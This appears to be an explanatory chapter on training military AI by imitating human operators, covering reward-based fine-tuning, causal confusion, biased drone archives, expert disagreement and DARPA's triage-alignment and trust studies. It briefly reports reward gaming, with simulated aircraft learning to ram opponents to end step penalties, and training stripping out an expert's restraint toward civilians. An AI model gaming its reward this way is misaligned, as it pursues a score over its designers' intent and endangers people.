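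Corbett's proposed solution is to use the leader's own plan as a demonstration. He considers two methods. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains one network to tell the plan's actions from the policy's, and rewards the policy for fooling it. This ignores the mission reward, so at best it reproduces the plan. Advantage-weighted actor-critic, or AWAC, keeps the mission reward and copies an action more strongly if it seems likely to do well. The weight on each action is

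exp(A / k)

where A is how much more reward the program expects from that action than from the policy's usual choice, and k is a setting. With k at 1, an action that looks 2 points better than usual gets a weight of 7.4, and one that looks 2 points worse gets 0.14.

Corbett had tested neither method on the planning task. A human plan gives the search a much better starting point than random movement. But the plan is a single example, and if the leader has overlooked the back road, the policy may not find it in six hours either.

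### Past the teacher, and away from the teacher's restraint

Training a policy on reward can correct its teacher's mistakes, but it can also remove the teacher's restraint. Suppose the supply driver always slows down past a farmhouse because children play there. If the reward counts only delivery time and damage to the vehicle, slowing down adds 20 seconds and earns nothing, so training can remove it as it would a bad habit.

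Better methods of combining imitation and reward remove this habit more reliably. Li and colleagues' second version stops copying the expert wherever another action has a higher expected reward. AWAC gives the slow approach a low weight for the same reason. Both methods keep what was useful about the expert, but only as measured by the reward. AGAMOTTO's reward counts enemy deaths, friendly deaths, distance and collisions with obstacles. It has no term for civilians, so if a leader's plan took a longer route to avoid an occupied house, nothing in the reward would favor keeping the detour.

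In Li and colleagues' simulator, trained aircraft learned to bring down the opponent with a missile, but they also learned to ram it. The researchers did not want this and gave no success reward for it. The aircraft may have learned to ram because a collision ended the fight, which stopped the penalties they received at every step for their distance from the opponent and for not pointing straight at it.

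Engineers can add a penalty for ramming, or for driving fast past farmhouses, but they have to think of it first, and imitation was attractive because nobody had to write such rules down. They can also keep a fixed amount of imitation throughout training. This preserves more of the expert's behaviour, including the bad habits, and limits how far the policy can improve. The best amount probably depends on the task. A missile-dodging routine should do whatever works, while a simulated enemy for pilot training should stay close to the behaviour it imitates.

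### AlphaDogfight and the flights that followed

The best-known case of software beating a human expert in air combat is DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the August 2020 final, in which a program by the small company Heron Systems beat a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger, 5–0 in a simulator. The program won mostly through very accurate head-on gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. Banger used tactics like those taught for the F-16, and he survived the early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring aggressively out of the program's plane of motion.

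Press accounts usually describe Heron's program as a product of reinforcement learning. DeMay and colleagues do not explain how Heron trained it, but they describe the practice opponents that their laboratory built for the competitors. The best of these learned without human input, by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeMay and colleagues also warn that extra rewards for "good" behaviour often encourage something the designers did not intend.

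DeMay and colleagues attribute the result to the program's accurate shooting, and they note that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real pilot has. The trials are therefore good evidence that software can outshoot an expert under those conditions. People often say instead that the machine used an attack human pilots avoid, because flying head-on at another aircraft risks a collision. That is plausible, but DeMay and colleagues do not say it, and the trials are weaker evidence for it. Li and colleagues' ramming aircraft are a clearer example of software winning by taking risks that human pilots avoid.

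DARPA planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. In 2023 its programme flew machine-learning agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range fights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. Helsing's Centaur has since flown a Gripen E. In a simulator, a collision only takes a few points off the agent's score, but these aircraft carry people, so engineers have to limit how close they may come to each other, regardless of how much reward a closer pass would bring.

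A policy that stays within such limits may not have learned a pilot's caution. To find out, testers would have to take situations where the human expert gave something up, such as the 20 seconds at the farmhouse, and count how often the retrained policy still does the same. Hit rate and total reward do not measure this, because a policy that has stopped slowing down will score better on both.

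## What recordings of operators leave out

A supply driver may slow down near a farmhouse because a briefing mentioned children. If no children are outside when she passes, the recording shows only a vehicle slowing down beside an empty yard. Operators also act on orders, radio traffic and memories of earlier trips, and a log of camera images and control inputs contains none of these.

Suppose the supply route crosses a bridge. The driver crosses it on 70 per cent of trips. On the other 30 per cent she turns back because she has heard over the radio that the far bank, which she can't see from the approach, is being shelled. A policy that receives only the camera image is wrong on 30 per cent of trips if it always crosses, and on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent if it copies her frequencies by crossing at random 70 per cent of the time. No policy that uses only the image can do better than 30 per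 cent. A thousand more recorded trips would give engineers a more precise estimate of how often she crosses, but the policy still couldn't tell whether the far bank was being shelled.

Picking an action at random gets a policy past the burnt-out lorry, but it does not work at the bridge, where only one action is right on any given day.

A policy may match the recordings almost perfectly by using a substitute for the missing information. If the driver approaches the bridge slowly whenever she has heard a warning, the policy can use her speed to predict whether she will turn back. But when the policy drives, it sets the speed itself, so it may turn back because it slowed down for a pothole, or cross under fire because it didn't slow down.

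### Causal confusion

A policy can learn to act on a cue that accompanied the expert's decision but did not cause it, a mistake called causal confusion. The standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network trains on images that include the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both predict the recorded braking well. On the road, the first network drives badly because it has learned to brake only when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

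de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. In the games they drew it on the screen as a number. With the number visible, a policy for the game Pong predicted held-back demonstrations better but scored fewer points when it played.

In one experiment, researchers trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error on recordings than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989). But when it drove, it covered only slightly more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, an average of 6.5 against 3.4. The collision counts varied so much between runs that this ratio is only a rough guide.

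Recordings alone often don't show which cue mattered, because the light and the braking always occur together in them. De Haan and colleagues therefore gather new evidence. They train one network that can work with any of its inputs hidden, vary which ones are hidden as it acts, and keep the combination that earns the most reward. Alternatively, they ask the expert about situations where the different versions would act differently. In two of the control tasks, the first approach identified the true causes within tens of trial runs.

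A second classic case is the car that stops and won't start moving again. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in a driving simulator, with a program as the expert. A car waiting at a red light is nearly always still waiting a tenth of a second later, so in the recordings a speed of zero almost always coincides with no throttle. The policy can learn to apply no throttle whenever the car is stationary, so that once it stops for a good reason, it never moves off.

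More data made the problem worse. Policies trained on 10 hours of driving ran out of time on 4 per cent of trips on empty roads in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather. With 100 hours, timeouts rose to 42 per cent and the success rate fell from 91 to 55 per cent. In the training town, with familiar weather, timeouts were about 1 and 2 per cent, so testing only there would have barely revealed the problem. Codevilla and colleagues attribute it to a lack of variety in the data, since the extra hours mostly added ordinary driving in the same town. They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which made it rely less on the speedometer reading, but some cars still got stuck.

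### Whether larger models still do it

These experiments are seven years old, but today's much larger vision-language-action models make the same kind of mistake. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested three of them on a simulated fast-food counter. Every training example began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one and then the fries, so whenever one burger was left, the fries came next. When a test began with a single burger, the models skipped it and reached for the fries.

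In a related test, the models had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. Averaged over these two tasks, they succeeded in 52.5 to 57.5 per cent of attempts. When asked for fries and then a drink, they succeeded in 0 to 15 per cent, and typically failed because they reached for the burger first. The same three models score between 97 and 99 per cent on a standard benchmark where the scenes hardly change. The researchers had built these patterns into the training data, so the results don't show how often large models fail in general. But human operators have fixed habits, and a drill that soldiers always perform in the same order would produce the same kind of data.

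Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested whether unlimited data would help by using a simulator to generate new demonstrations throughout training. Policies given a history of observations fitted the demonstrations better than policies without one, but could perform worse at the task. In separate tests with fixed data sets, policies trained on 30,000 or 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same source. Enlarging the network to 540 million parameters did not remove the difference.

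Park and Levine do not claim to know the cause. The policies given a history may be copying their own previous actions, or they may have more inputs that can take unfamiliar values. The demonstrations also came from scripts designed to resemble human movement, not from people.

The variety of the data seems to matter more than the amount. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes the problem in large robot data sets to low variety within each collection and large differences between collections. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), more data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation. In the dashboard example, ten thousand more hours with a working brake light would not help. An hour with the bulb removed might, but engineers would collect that hour only if they already suspected the light.

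### A zoomed view that means "hostile"

Military recordings probably contain many cues of this kind. Suppose a drone operator is watching a road through a wide camera view. She decides that a pickup is hostile because of a radio report and the way the pickup left the road. She then zooms in to follow it and marks it as hostile. The log contains the images and the mark but not the radio report. Almost every vehicle marked hostile in the log appears in a zoomed view.

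Suppose the recordings cover 1,000 vehicles, of which operators marked 100 as hostile. They zoomed in on 95 of those and on 5 of the other 900. A policy that marks a vehicle as hostile whenever the view is zoomed agrees with the operators on 95 + 895 = 990 vehicles, or 99 per cent. Testing on held-back recordings would not expose the flaw, because the operators in them zoomed for the same reason. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern, in which causally confused policies have a low error in open-loop tests but perform poorly when they act.

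Now the policy controls the camera. If engineers program it to zoom in on every vehicle for a better look, it marks all 1,000 as hostile, including the 900 harmless ones, and if it never zooms, it misses all 100 hostile ones. Training it to copy the operators' zooming would not help, because they zoomed in after deciding that a vehicle was hostile, and the policy cannot make that decision without the zoom. It would also mark a vehicle as hostile whenever it zoomed in by accident.

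Engineers who suspect the problem can test for it by enlarging part of a wide image to imitate a zoom. If the mark changes although the vehicle is the same, the policy is relying on the zoom. Fixing this is harder, because showing every vehicle at the same low resolution removes both the cue and the detail that may distinguish a rocket launcher from a length of pipe. *When Listening Becomes Easier* mentions a compromise from robotics that hides the view from a robot's wrist camera only while its gripper is closed. The equivalent here would be to train the hostile-or-harmless decision only on images from before the operator zoomed in.

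Pfrommer and colleagues use the engineers' control over starting conditions to work out which inputs to hide. For the drone, this might mean starting recording sessions at random zoom levels, so that the initial zoom gives no information about the vehicle. They tried the method on two simple simulated tasks. Neither remedy gives the policy the radio report, so it would still lack one of the operator's two reasons.

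### Reading its own actions as evidence

A related error affects sequence models, which predict the next item from everything that came before, as a chatbot predicts the next word. A sequence model that flies a drone would choose each action from the record of the mission so far, including past actions. In the training data, those actions came from an expert who knew things that the record does not contain, but in use they come from the model, which lacks that knowledge.

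*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of her choices learns that she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. Because it treats this guess as if the expert had made it, it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the real chance is one half.

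For the supply vehicle, the boxes could be two tracks, only one of which army engineers have cleared of mines. The drivers in the recordings had been told which one. A model without that briefing might turn left at random and then drive on at full speed, because in the recordings a left turn always led to a cleared track.

The system may not correct the error even after bad results. In a second example from Ortega and colleagues, a player repeatedly chooses among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best and picks it 60 per cent of the time, and picks each of the others 10 per cent of the time.

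Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best arm (0.25 against 0.75), so the odds of arm 3 against any other arm should fall to a third of what they were. But the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, and the expert is six times as likely to pick an arm if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1). Together, these change the odds by a factor of

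6 × 1/3 = 2

The loss doubles the model's odds that arm 3 is the best, raising the probability from 20 to 33 per cent when it should have fallen to about 8 per cent.

In one of the three published runs, the model chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times and a different arm was best. In another, the model also settled on a wrong arm. In three further runs, the researchers had the model learn only from the results of its actions and not from having chosen them. In all three, it ended up mostly choosing the best arm.

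Ortega and colleagues stress that this is "not a problem of data sparsity", since it would persist even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of events. One remedy is to have an expert who knows the answer label the model's choices, as in DAgger. Plain DAgger becomes less useful as the model gets more accurate, but here the expert's labels remain necessary however good the model is. In 2021 the researchers considered the problem open when only recordings are available.

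The error is negligible when the observations reveal what the expert knew. For example, a model that can detect the white tape marking a cleared track does not need the operator's briefing. The danger is greatest when the decisive information never appears on camera. A model that has begun an attack run might treat the run itself as evidence that somebody confirmed the target, because every attack run in the recordings followed a confirmation.

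### Half a million hours of drone video

The war in Ukraine has produced huge amounts of video that could train military AI. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had collected 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews by the end of 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). It was designed to show the military the feeds of all nearby crews on one screen, and Gizmodo reports that the people running it realised only later that the video could train AI. UNITED24 Media describes a Ukrainian plan to share millions of labelled frames with local companies and allies for automated targeting.

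DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, began offering another collection in June 2026. It contains more than 500,000 hours of footage and is available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. The company's chief executive expects users to apply it to intelligence, offensive and defensive operations, and supply runs into dangerous areas. He also mentions commercial deliveries and remote sensing. He did not name the company's defence customers or the sources of the footage.

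The labels cover objects seen from the air, types of vehicle and activity on the ground. They suit a target recogniser, which needs only pictures and the names of what is in them. Someone who knows nothing about the mission can add those names years later. Cloning an operator requires much more, including her control inputs at each moment and the information she had when she made them. DefenseScoop's article doesn't mention either of these, or failed missions or decisions not to strike. Some of this material may exist in the crews' own files, but a buyer who wants to copy operators should ask for it before judging the data by its hours of recordings.

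Engineers could estimate the pilot's missing inputs from the motion of the picture, which shows roughly how the drone moved. But the footage doesn't show why the pilot circled a building twice. She may have been looking for civilians, waiting for permission or struggling with the wind.

Judging by the labels that DefenseScoop describes, such footage can train software to find vehicles and people. The Japan Times goes further than those labels support when it writes that the footage can train AI "to make decisions on the battlefield". An armed drone could combine the software with a rule to attack whatever it finds. Its decisions would then reflect the rule and whoever wrote it, rather than the thousands of pilots who filmed the war.

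### Restraint leaves fewer records

Recordings also over-represent decisions to strike. Crews have good reasons to keep video of a strike, because it has a definite time, a target and a result that commanders want to confirm. When an operator decides to leave a vehicle alone, the video may show only an uneventful flight, and somebody may delete it to free up storage.

Suppose crews observe 1,000 vehicles and strike 100 of them. They keep the video of 90 per cent of the strikes and 5 per cent of the cases where they held back. The archive then contains 90 strikes and 45 cases of restraint, so strikes make up two-thirds of the recorded cases, although the crews struck only one vehicle in ten. A policy trained on the archive learns from examples that make the crews seem far more willing to strike than they were.

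If engineers know how much video the crews kept, they can correct for this by giving each case of restraint 18 times the weight of a strike (90 ÷ 5). This assumes that the 45 surviving cases are typical of the 900, which they may not be if crews kept mainly the cases that led to an argument or a complaint. Reweighting also can't help if the archive contains no cases of restraint, as in TNO's air-defence data, where every example ended in a launch.

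Even a complete archive would be hard to label. A crew that flies past a truck may have judged it harmless, been saving its only munition, or never noticed it. The video would look the same in all three cases, but only the first is an example of judgement.

Failures are probably under-represented too. When jamming cuts the link or the enemy shoots the drone down, the video stops just before it would show what the operator should have done differently.

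### Recording the reasons

Engineers could address this by logging radio messages, orders, maps and messages between crews along with the images. At the bridge, the radio log would contain the reason for every case of turning back, so the policy's error could in principle fall from 30 per cent to zero.

Training the policy on radio logs works only if it receives the same information in use, and jamming may cut off a radio warning. Even then, engineers could use the logs to find trips where the driver knew something the policy won't know. They could remove those trips from the training data or use them to test how the policy behaves without the information.

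Each additional input can give the policy another false cue. If the inputs include when the operator armed the weapon, the policy may learn to treat an armed weapon as a sign that the target is hostile. Engineers therefore have to withhold some of the recorded data from the policy and use it only for checking.

Researchers have tested eye tracking as a form of richer logging. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to steer a network towards the parts of the image that mattered to them. In the dashboard example, the driver's gaze would be on the pedestrian rather than the brake light. But gaze recordings don't capture what she concluded from what she saw, or an order she heard an hour earlier.

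Operators can also state their reasons, as Scout AI's test drivers do. This addresses the right problem, since Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". Codevilla and colleagues' data set shows what an ideal record of reasons would look like. It labelled, at each moment, whether the expert was stopping for a pedestrian, a car or a traffic light, although the researchers did not use these labels in training. The labels were exact because the expert was a program whose reasons were written in its code.

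People's reports of their own reasons can be unreliable. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the swap, and some justified the choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. They had unknowingly made up these reasons afterwards. An operator who explains a strike the next day may do the same. She may also adjust her explanation because she knows her superiors may read it.

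The advantage of interviews over spoken remarks and written notes is that an interviewer can ask about events that never happened. Even if the driver crossed the bridge on every recorded trip, asking her "What would have made you turn back?" may produce a useful answer. But she is still predicting her own behavior, away from the pressures of the trip.

Engineers can test a stated reason. If the driver says she slowed down because of the children, they can put her in a simulator, remove any mention of children from the briefing and see whether she still slows down at the farmhouse. If she does, her explanation was wrong or incomplete, and a policy trained on it would learn the wrong rule. Testing each reason takes an expert's time, so nobody will do it for half a million hours of video. It is more realistic for the few decisions where a false reason could get somebody killed.

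## Whose judgement is copied when experts disagree

Suppose five officers separately watch the same scene of a pickup approaching a checkpoint without slowing down. Three hold fire and two engage. They all have the same information, so fuller logs of orders and radio traffic would not explain the difference.

A policy that copies how often the officers chose each option engages 40 per cent of the time. A policy that always picks the most common choice never engages, so it ignores the judgement of two experienced officers. Neither policy reproduces any officer's reasoning. For example, one officer may have fired because the pickup was seconds from the barrier, and would have waited if it had been further away, but the recordings contain only her decision to fire.

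Picking at random can also produce a pair of decisions that none of the five officers would make. Suppose a second pickup arrives in the same way and each officer would decide as before, so two would engage both pickups and three would engage neither. A policy that chooses at random each time, with a 0.4 probability of engaging, engages only one of the two pickups in 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of cases.

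An open-loop test gives a higher score to a policy that always copies the majority. If 60 per cent of officers would hold fire and 40 per cent would engage, a policy that always holds fire agrees with a randomly chosen officer 60 per cent of the time, while one that matches the officers' frequencies agrees only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. The most common action in the data also depends on who recorded the most. If each officer who engages supplied twice as many recordings as each of the others, four of every seven examples would show firing, and a policy that copies the most common action would always engage, although no officer had changed their mind.

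Engineers can keep the officers' judgements separate by training one policy per officer, or by giving a single policy the officer's name as an input. Somebody then has to decide which officer the system will copy.

### When a copy beats its teachers

Taking the most common answer makes sense if the minority made mistakes. If the scene has a right answer and each of the five officers finds it 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are right is 84 per cent. A policy that follows the majority is therefore right more often than any single officer, while one that gives each answer as often as the officers do is right only 70 per cent of the time.

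Averaging also reduces random errors in control tasks. If a driver's steering is typically off by 2 degrees in random directions, the average over 100 nearly identical views is typically off by only 2/√100 = 0.2 degrees. The clones in *Learning to Fly* flew more smoothly than their pilots for a similar reason.

Copying does not remove errors that the teachers share. If a driver always steers 1 degree too far left, the average of the driver's actions is also 1 degree too far left. If a decoy leaves each officer with only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time. A clone can be steadier than its teachers, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of them make without outside information, such as a reward or a better expert.

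Engineers can't easily tell from the recordings whether the five officers split because some made random mistakes about a clear case or because they disagree about how much danger soldiers should accept to protect a driver who could be a civilian. To find out, they could show each officer the same scene again a month later. If the officers often contradict themselves, much of the split is probably random error. If they repeat their answers, following the majority means choosing one view of acceptable risk over another.

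Some operators' flaws are so consistent that a policy learns them as if they were skill. If operators react slowly at the end of a night shift and the policy receives the time of day, it can learn to react slowly at that hour. A crew may also habitually treat any man on a motorcycle as a fighter, which is unlawful. This habit is easy to predict, so a policy that copies it does well on held-back recordings from that crew. A habit that endangers people where one crew flies could then spread to every drone that runs the policy. Reviewers can delete the examples if they recognise the habit as wrong.

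### China's virtual commander

A war game may need commanders with realistic flaws. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, a 2024 report by Chen in the South China Morning Post, describes a "virtual commander" that researchers at China's National Defence University built to mirror human commanders' experience, thought patterns, personality and flaws. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* adds that the system can adopt the styles of famous generals, such as the aggressive Peng Dehuai or the cautious Lin Biao. The researchers limited its memory so that, like a person, it forgets some of what it knows when the memory is full. It is meant to stand in for senior commanders, because too few are available for large simulated campaigns.

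This probably isn't imitation learning, despite the resemblance, because Peng and Lin both died in the 1970s and nobody could have logged their decisions at a console. The underlying paper is probably *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025). Its lead researcher, college and journal match those in the press reports, although the reports date the publication to May 2024. Its abstract describes a framework based on naturalistic decision-making, a theory about how experienced people decide in real conditions, often by recognising a situation as similar to earlier ones. It doesn't mention training on recordings of commanders or any test results. If the researchers set the virtual commander's personality by hand, its flaws are the ones they think a commander like Peng had, and could differ from those his actual decisions would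 reveal.

An earlier case also calls for caution about the press claims. In January 2024 the same newspaper reported, based on another article in the same journal, that a Chinese military AI had been connected to commercial chatbots. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) found that the article contained a theoretical proposal and three prompts that the researchers had typed in themselves. This is a good reason to want test results before believing EurAsian Times' statement that the virtual commander has identified new threats and devised plans to defeat them, though it does not show that the newspaper's report on the system is wrong.

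Chen reports that the virtual commander is confined to the laboratory because only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise China's forces. The official position on human command has not weakened since. War on the Rocks counted 153 articles in the army's newspaper in 2025 that asserted that human commanders have final authority over AI-enabled operations, up from 45 in 2018. Much of that increase reflects growth in the newspaper's overall coverage of AI, from 967 articles to 2,513.

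### In the Moment

DARPA has tried a different way of modelling an individual decision-maker, starting with measurements of real people. Its *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced the In the Moment programme, which deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. Ordinary AI tests compare output with an answer key, but nobody can write one if two experienced leaders would choose differently in the same situation.

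The programme began with battlefield triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* lists the criteria for a suitable subject, which triage meets: high stakes, limited information, a fast pace, a lot of uncertainty and frequent disagreement among experts. DARPA planned 24 months on triage in small units, then 18 months on mass-casualty events. It has since added cyber defence, and researchers funded by the programme have applied its approach to civilian decisions in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

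DARPA borrowed its standard of success from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ or a tumour ends, so researchers call a program's performance comparable to a human's if, over many trials, its outlines fall within the range of those drawn by experts. For the pickup at the checkpoint, both firing and holding fire would meet this standard, since experts did both. A mistake that most experts make would also meet it.

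The programme therefore also tries to describe what makes one expert differ from another. DARPA uses the term "key decision-making attribute" for something that shapes an expert's difficult decisions apart from competence, such as values or the way the expert handles uncertainty. It has no fixed list of attributes, and wants to find ones that predict trust. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present the evaluation team's results for four:

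- Merit focus is how far a medic prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how far a medic prioritises patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
- Personal safety is how far medics put their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far a medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

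Researchers score attributes by asking people to choose between options in written scenarios. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) contains an early set. In one scenario, an ambulance worker has just loaded a wounded man when she hears that he is an armed robber. The clerk he shot is inside the shop, in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for only one patient. Keeping the robber on board scores high on continuing care, the tendency to stay with a current patient, and swapping him for the clerk scores low.

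A single choice like this can be misleading. Someone who unloads the robber may care a great deal about staying with patients but blame him for the shooting, which is a judgement about merit. The scores are more reliable if the scenarios separate these two motives, for example by including one in which neither patient is to blame.

Whereas behaviour cloning copies recorded actions, this approach reduces a person to a few scores and uses them to adjust a language model that already has general medical knowledge. It needs much less data from each expert, and a unit could switch the system from one medic's priorities to another's without retraining it. But the scores carry over only the attributes that researchers thought to measure. The language model supplies the rest of the decision, including any explanation.

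### Steering a language model

Hu and colleagues steered language models with written instructions. Their 62 scenarios cover six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (an earlier name for much the same idea as merit focus). For each attribute, they wrote one prompt describing a decision-maker who is high on it and another describing one who is low.

The prompts alone did not always overcome a model's own preferences, so the researchers asked each question five times with each prompt and subtracted one set of votes from the other. For a high target, the score of an option is

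votes with the high prompt − votes with the low prompt

and for a low target the subtraction is reversed. Suppose a model strongly prefers option A and picks it five times out of five with the high prompt and four out of five with the low one. A simple majority would choose A for both targets. With subtraction, A scores 5 − 4 = 1 for the high target and 4 − 5 = −1 for the low one, while B scores −1 and 1. The system therefore chooses A for the high target and B for the low target. In effect, it ignores how much the model likes A and responds to the small change that the prompt made.

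The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched about half of the targets without instructions. With prompts it matched 80 per cent of the high targets and 76 per cent of the low ones, and with subtraction it matched 83 and 86 per cent. Another model, Falcon, fell from 61 per cent of the high targets without instructions to 47 per cent with subtraction, and matched only 49 per cent of the low ones. The scenario writers assigned the labels themselves and meant them to be obvious. A high score therefore shows that a model follows an instruction such as "be risk-averse", which is much easier than deciding as a particular medic would.

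The problem persisted in newer models. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) used the same scenarios and prompts, without the subtraction. A model that gives the same answer whatever the instruction scores 50 per cent, because that answer can't match both the high and the low target. Four prompted models scored between 66 and 75 per cent on average, and one with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion. A separate system built on a model of human values averaged 83 per cent, but scored only 50 per cent on fairness.

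*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families on 1,248 variants of emergency triage cases. Triage involves a trade-off between missing a serious case and treating a mild one as urgent. Without instructions, all the models leaned towards safety, but how far they leaned varied between models and settings and was hard for clinicians to anticipate. When the researchers told the Claude models how to weigh the two errors, each shifted in the right direction, though generally by less than asked. A system set to a medic's priorities may therefore still partly reflect the model's defaults. Hu and colleagues warn that those defaults can include biases from the model's training text, so a copied decision can contain biases that the medic never had.

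A medic usually scores somewhere between high and low on an attribute, and several attributes can matter for the same casualty. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) tests whether a model can follow intermediate values and trade one attribute against another. Each possible answer needs a score on every relevant attribute, so somebody still has to judge, for instance, how much favouritism a choice involves.

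### What the medics trusted

DARPA's main hypothesis is that people will be more willing to delegate a difficult decision to a system that decides as they would. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024), then the programme's manager, defines trust for this purpose as that willingness to delegate, and contrasts this with the usual focus on performance measures such as error rates.

McVay and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 64 of the 75 military medical personnel recruited from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Most of the recruits were combat medics. Each participant first answered the scenarios that measure attributes, then saw decisions by several AI systems and rated how much they trusted each system. Some systems were set to match the participant's scores closely, some were set to differ from them, and a baseline was not adjusted to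 anyone.

Closer alignment predicted higher trust. For each one-unit increase in the alignment score, trust rose by 0.257 points (the slope, B) with one attribute at a time and by 0.289 points with several attributes together. Both results are statistically significant, but the relationship is weak. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.23, so alignment accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings.

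The participants' choices were much more decisive. When they had to delegate to either the aligned system or the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. Each one-unit increase in alignment multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.75, which would turn an even chance into a 73 per cent chance. But participants could not refuse both, so even a medic who would never let software decide whom to treat had to pick one. The 85 per cent therefore does not mean that medics were willing to use the system. DARPA had planned to include a human triage professional as a comparison, but McVay and colleagues report no such result.

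The researchers also tested whether written answers predict what people do in a more realistic setting, a virtual reality triage exercise where participants could move around and choose their own actions. McVay and colleagues report that the attribute scores predicted behaviour such as the order of treatment, evacuation decisions and responses to a threat. They do not report effect sizes, so it is unclear how well a questionnaire can replace watching a medic at work.

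None of these results shows that the aligned system made better decisions. The researchers measured agreement and trust, and a medic can trust a system because it makes the same mistakes she does. Affiliation focus is the most worrying example. Suppose a medic tends to treat soldiers from her own unit before strangers with worse injuries. A system that matches her scores will do the same, and she may trust it more than one that goes strictly by medical need. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment. The trust measure also leaves out the stranger, who has the most to lose from this favouritism.

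Ravichandran and colleagues show how a small instruction can produce this kind of result. In their example, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. The unadjusted model prioritises the thief, but with a high target for moral desert it prioritises the other person because he has more "moral merit". *DecisionFlow* (2025) reuses the triage attributes as "target biases", and one of its targets is low fairness. Researchers need such settings to test whether steering works in both directions, but a deployed system would not need all of them.

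DARPA made one part of the programme responsible for legal, moral and ethical advice. The hardest task for that part may be separating legitimate differences in judgement from faults. Whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current one seems to be a matter on which medics can legitimately differ, while putting one's own unit first seems to be a fault, however many medics do it. A system could copy a medic's score for searching and set the score for favouring their own unit to zero, although the medic might then trust it less.

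### A vehicle the Marines thought they had trained

Soldiers might also trust a machine because they taught it themselves. Yurkovich (2020), in *This Is My Robot*, tested this with 40 Marines at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina. They all steered a small tracked robot through hallways, rooms and a courtyard in a video game. About half were told that the robot was learning from how they played. The others were told that they were learning what the robot could do, and that its autonomous mode was the best in Silicon Valley.

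Each Marine then chose between remote control and autonomous mode for a real robot that would scout a building. Of the 19 who believed they had trained it, 12 chose autonomy, compared with 9 of the 21 in the other group. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.167). The experimenters told Marines who had chosen remote control that the controller was broken, so everyone used autonomous mode. Afterwards, the first group gave the robot an average trust score of 4.79 out of 7 and the other group gave it 4.96, which is not a significant difference. The two groups also looked at the robot's video feed about equally often while doing another task.

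A hidden researcher drove the supposedly autonomous robot, and the game recorded no data for training it. For participants who had supposedly trained the robot, he imitated four of their choices in the game, including how fast they crossed the courtyard and whether they stopped to inspect a box. The experiment therefore tested the effect of believing that the robot had learned from them, combined with a rough imitation of a few of their habits. Bad weather and training commitments cut the number of participants from a planned 50 to 40.

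The clearest difference was in effort. The Marines who thought they were teaching averaged 19 minutes on the game's lessons, compared with 15 for the others. The extra effort could be useful to engineers who need good demonstrations, but it does not show that the Marines trusted the result.

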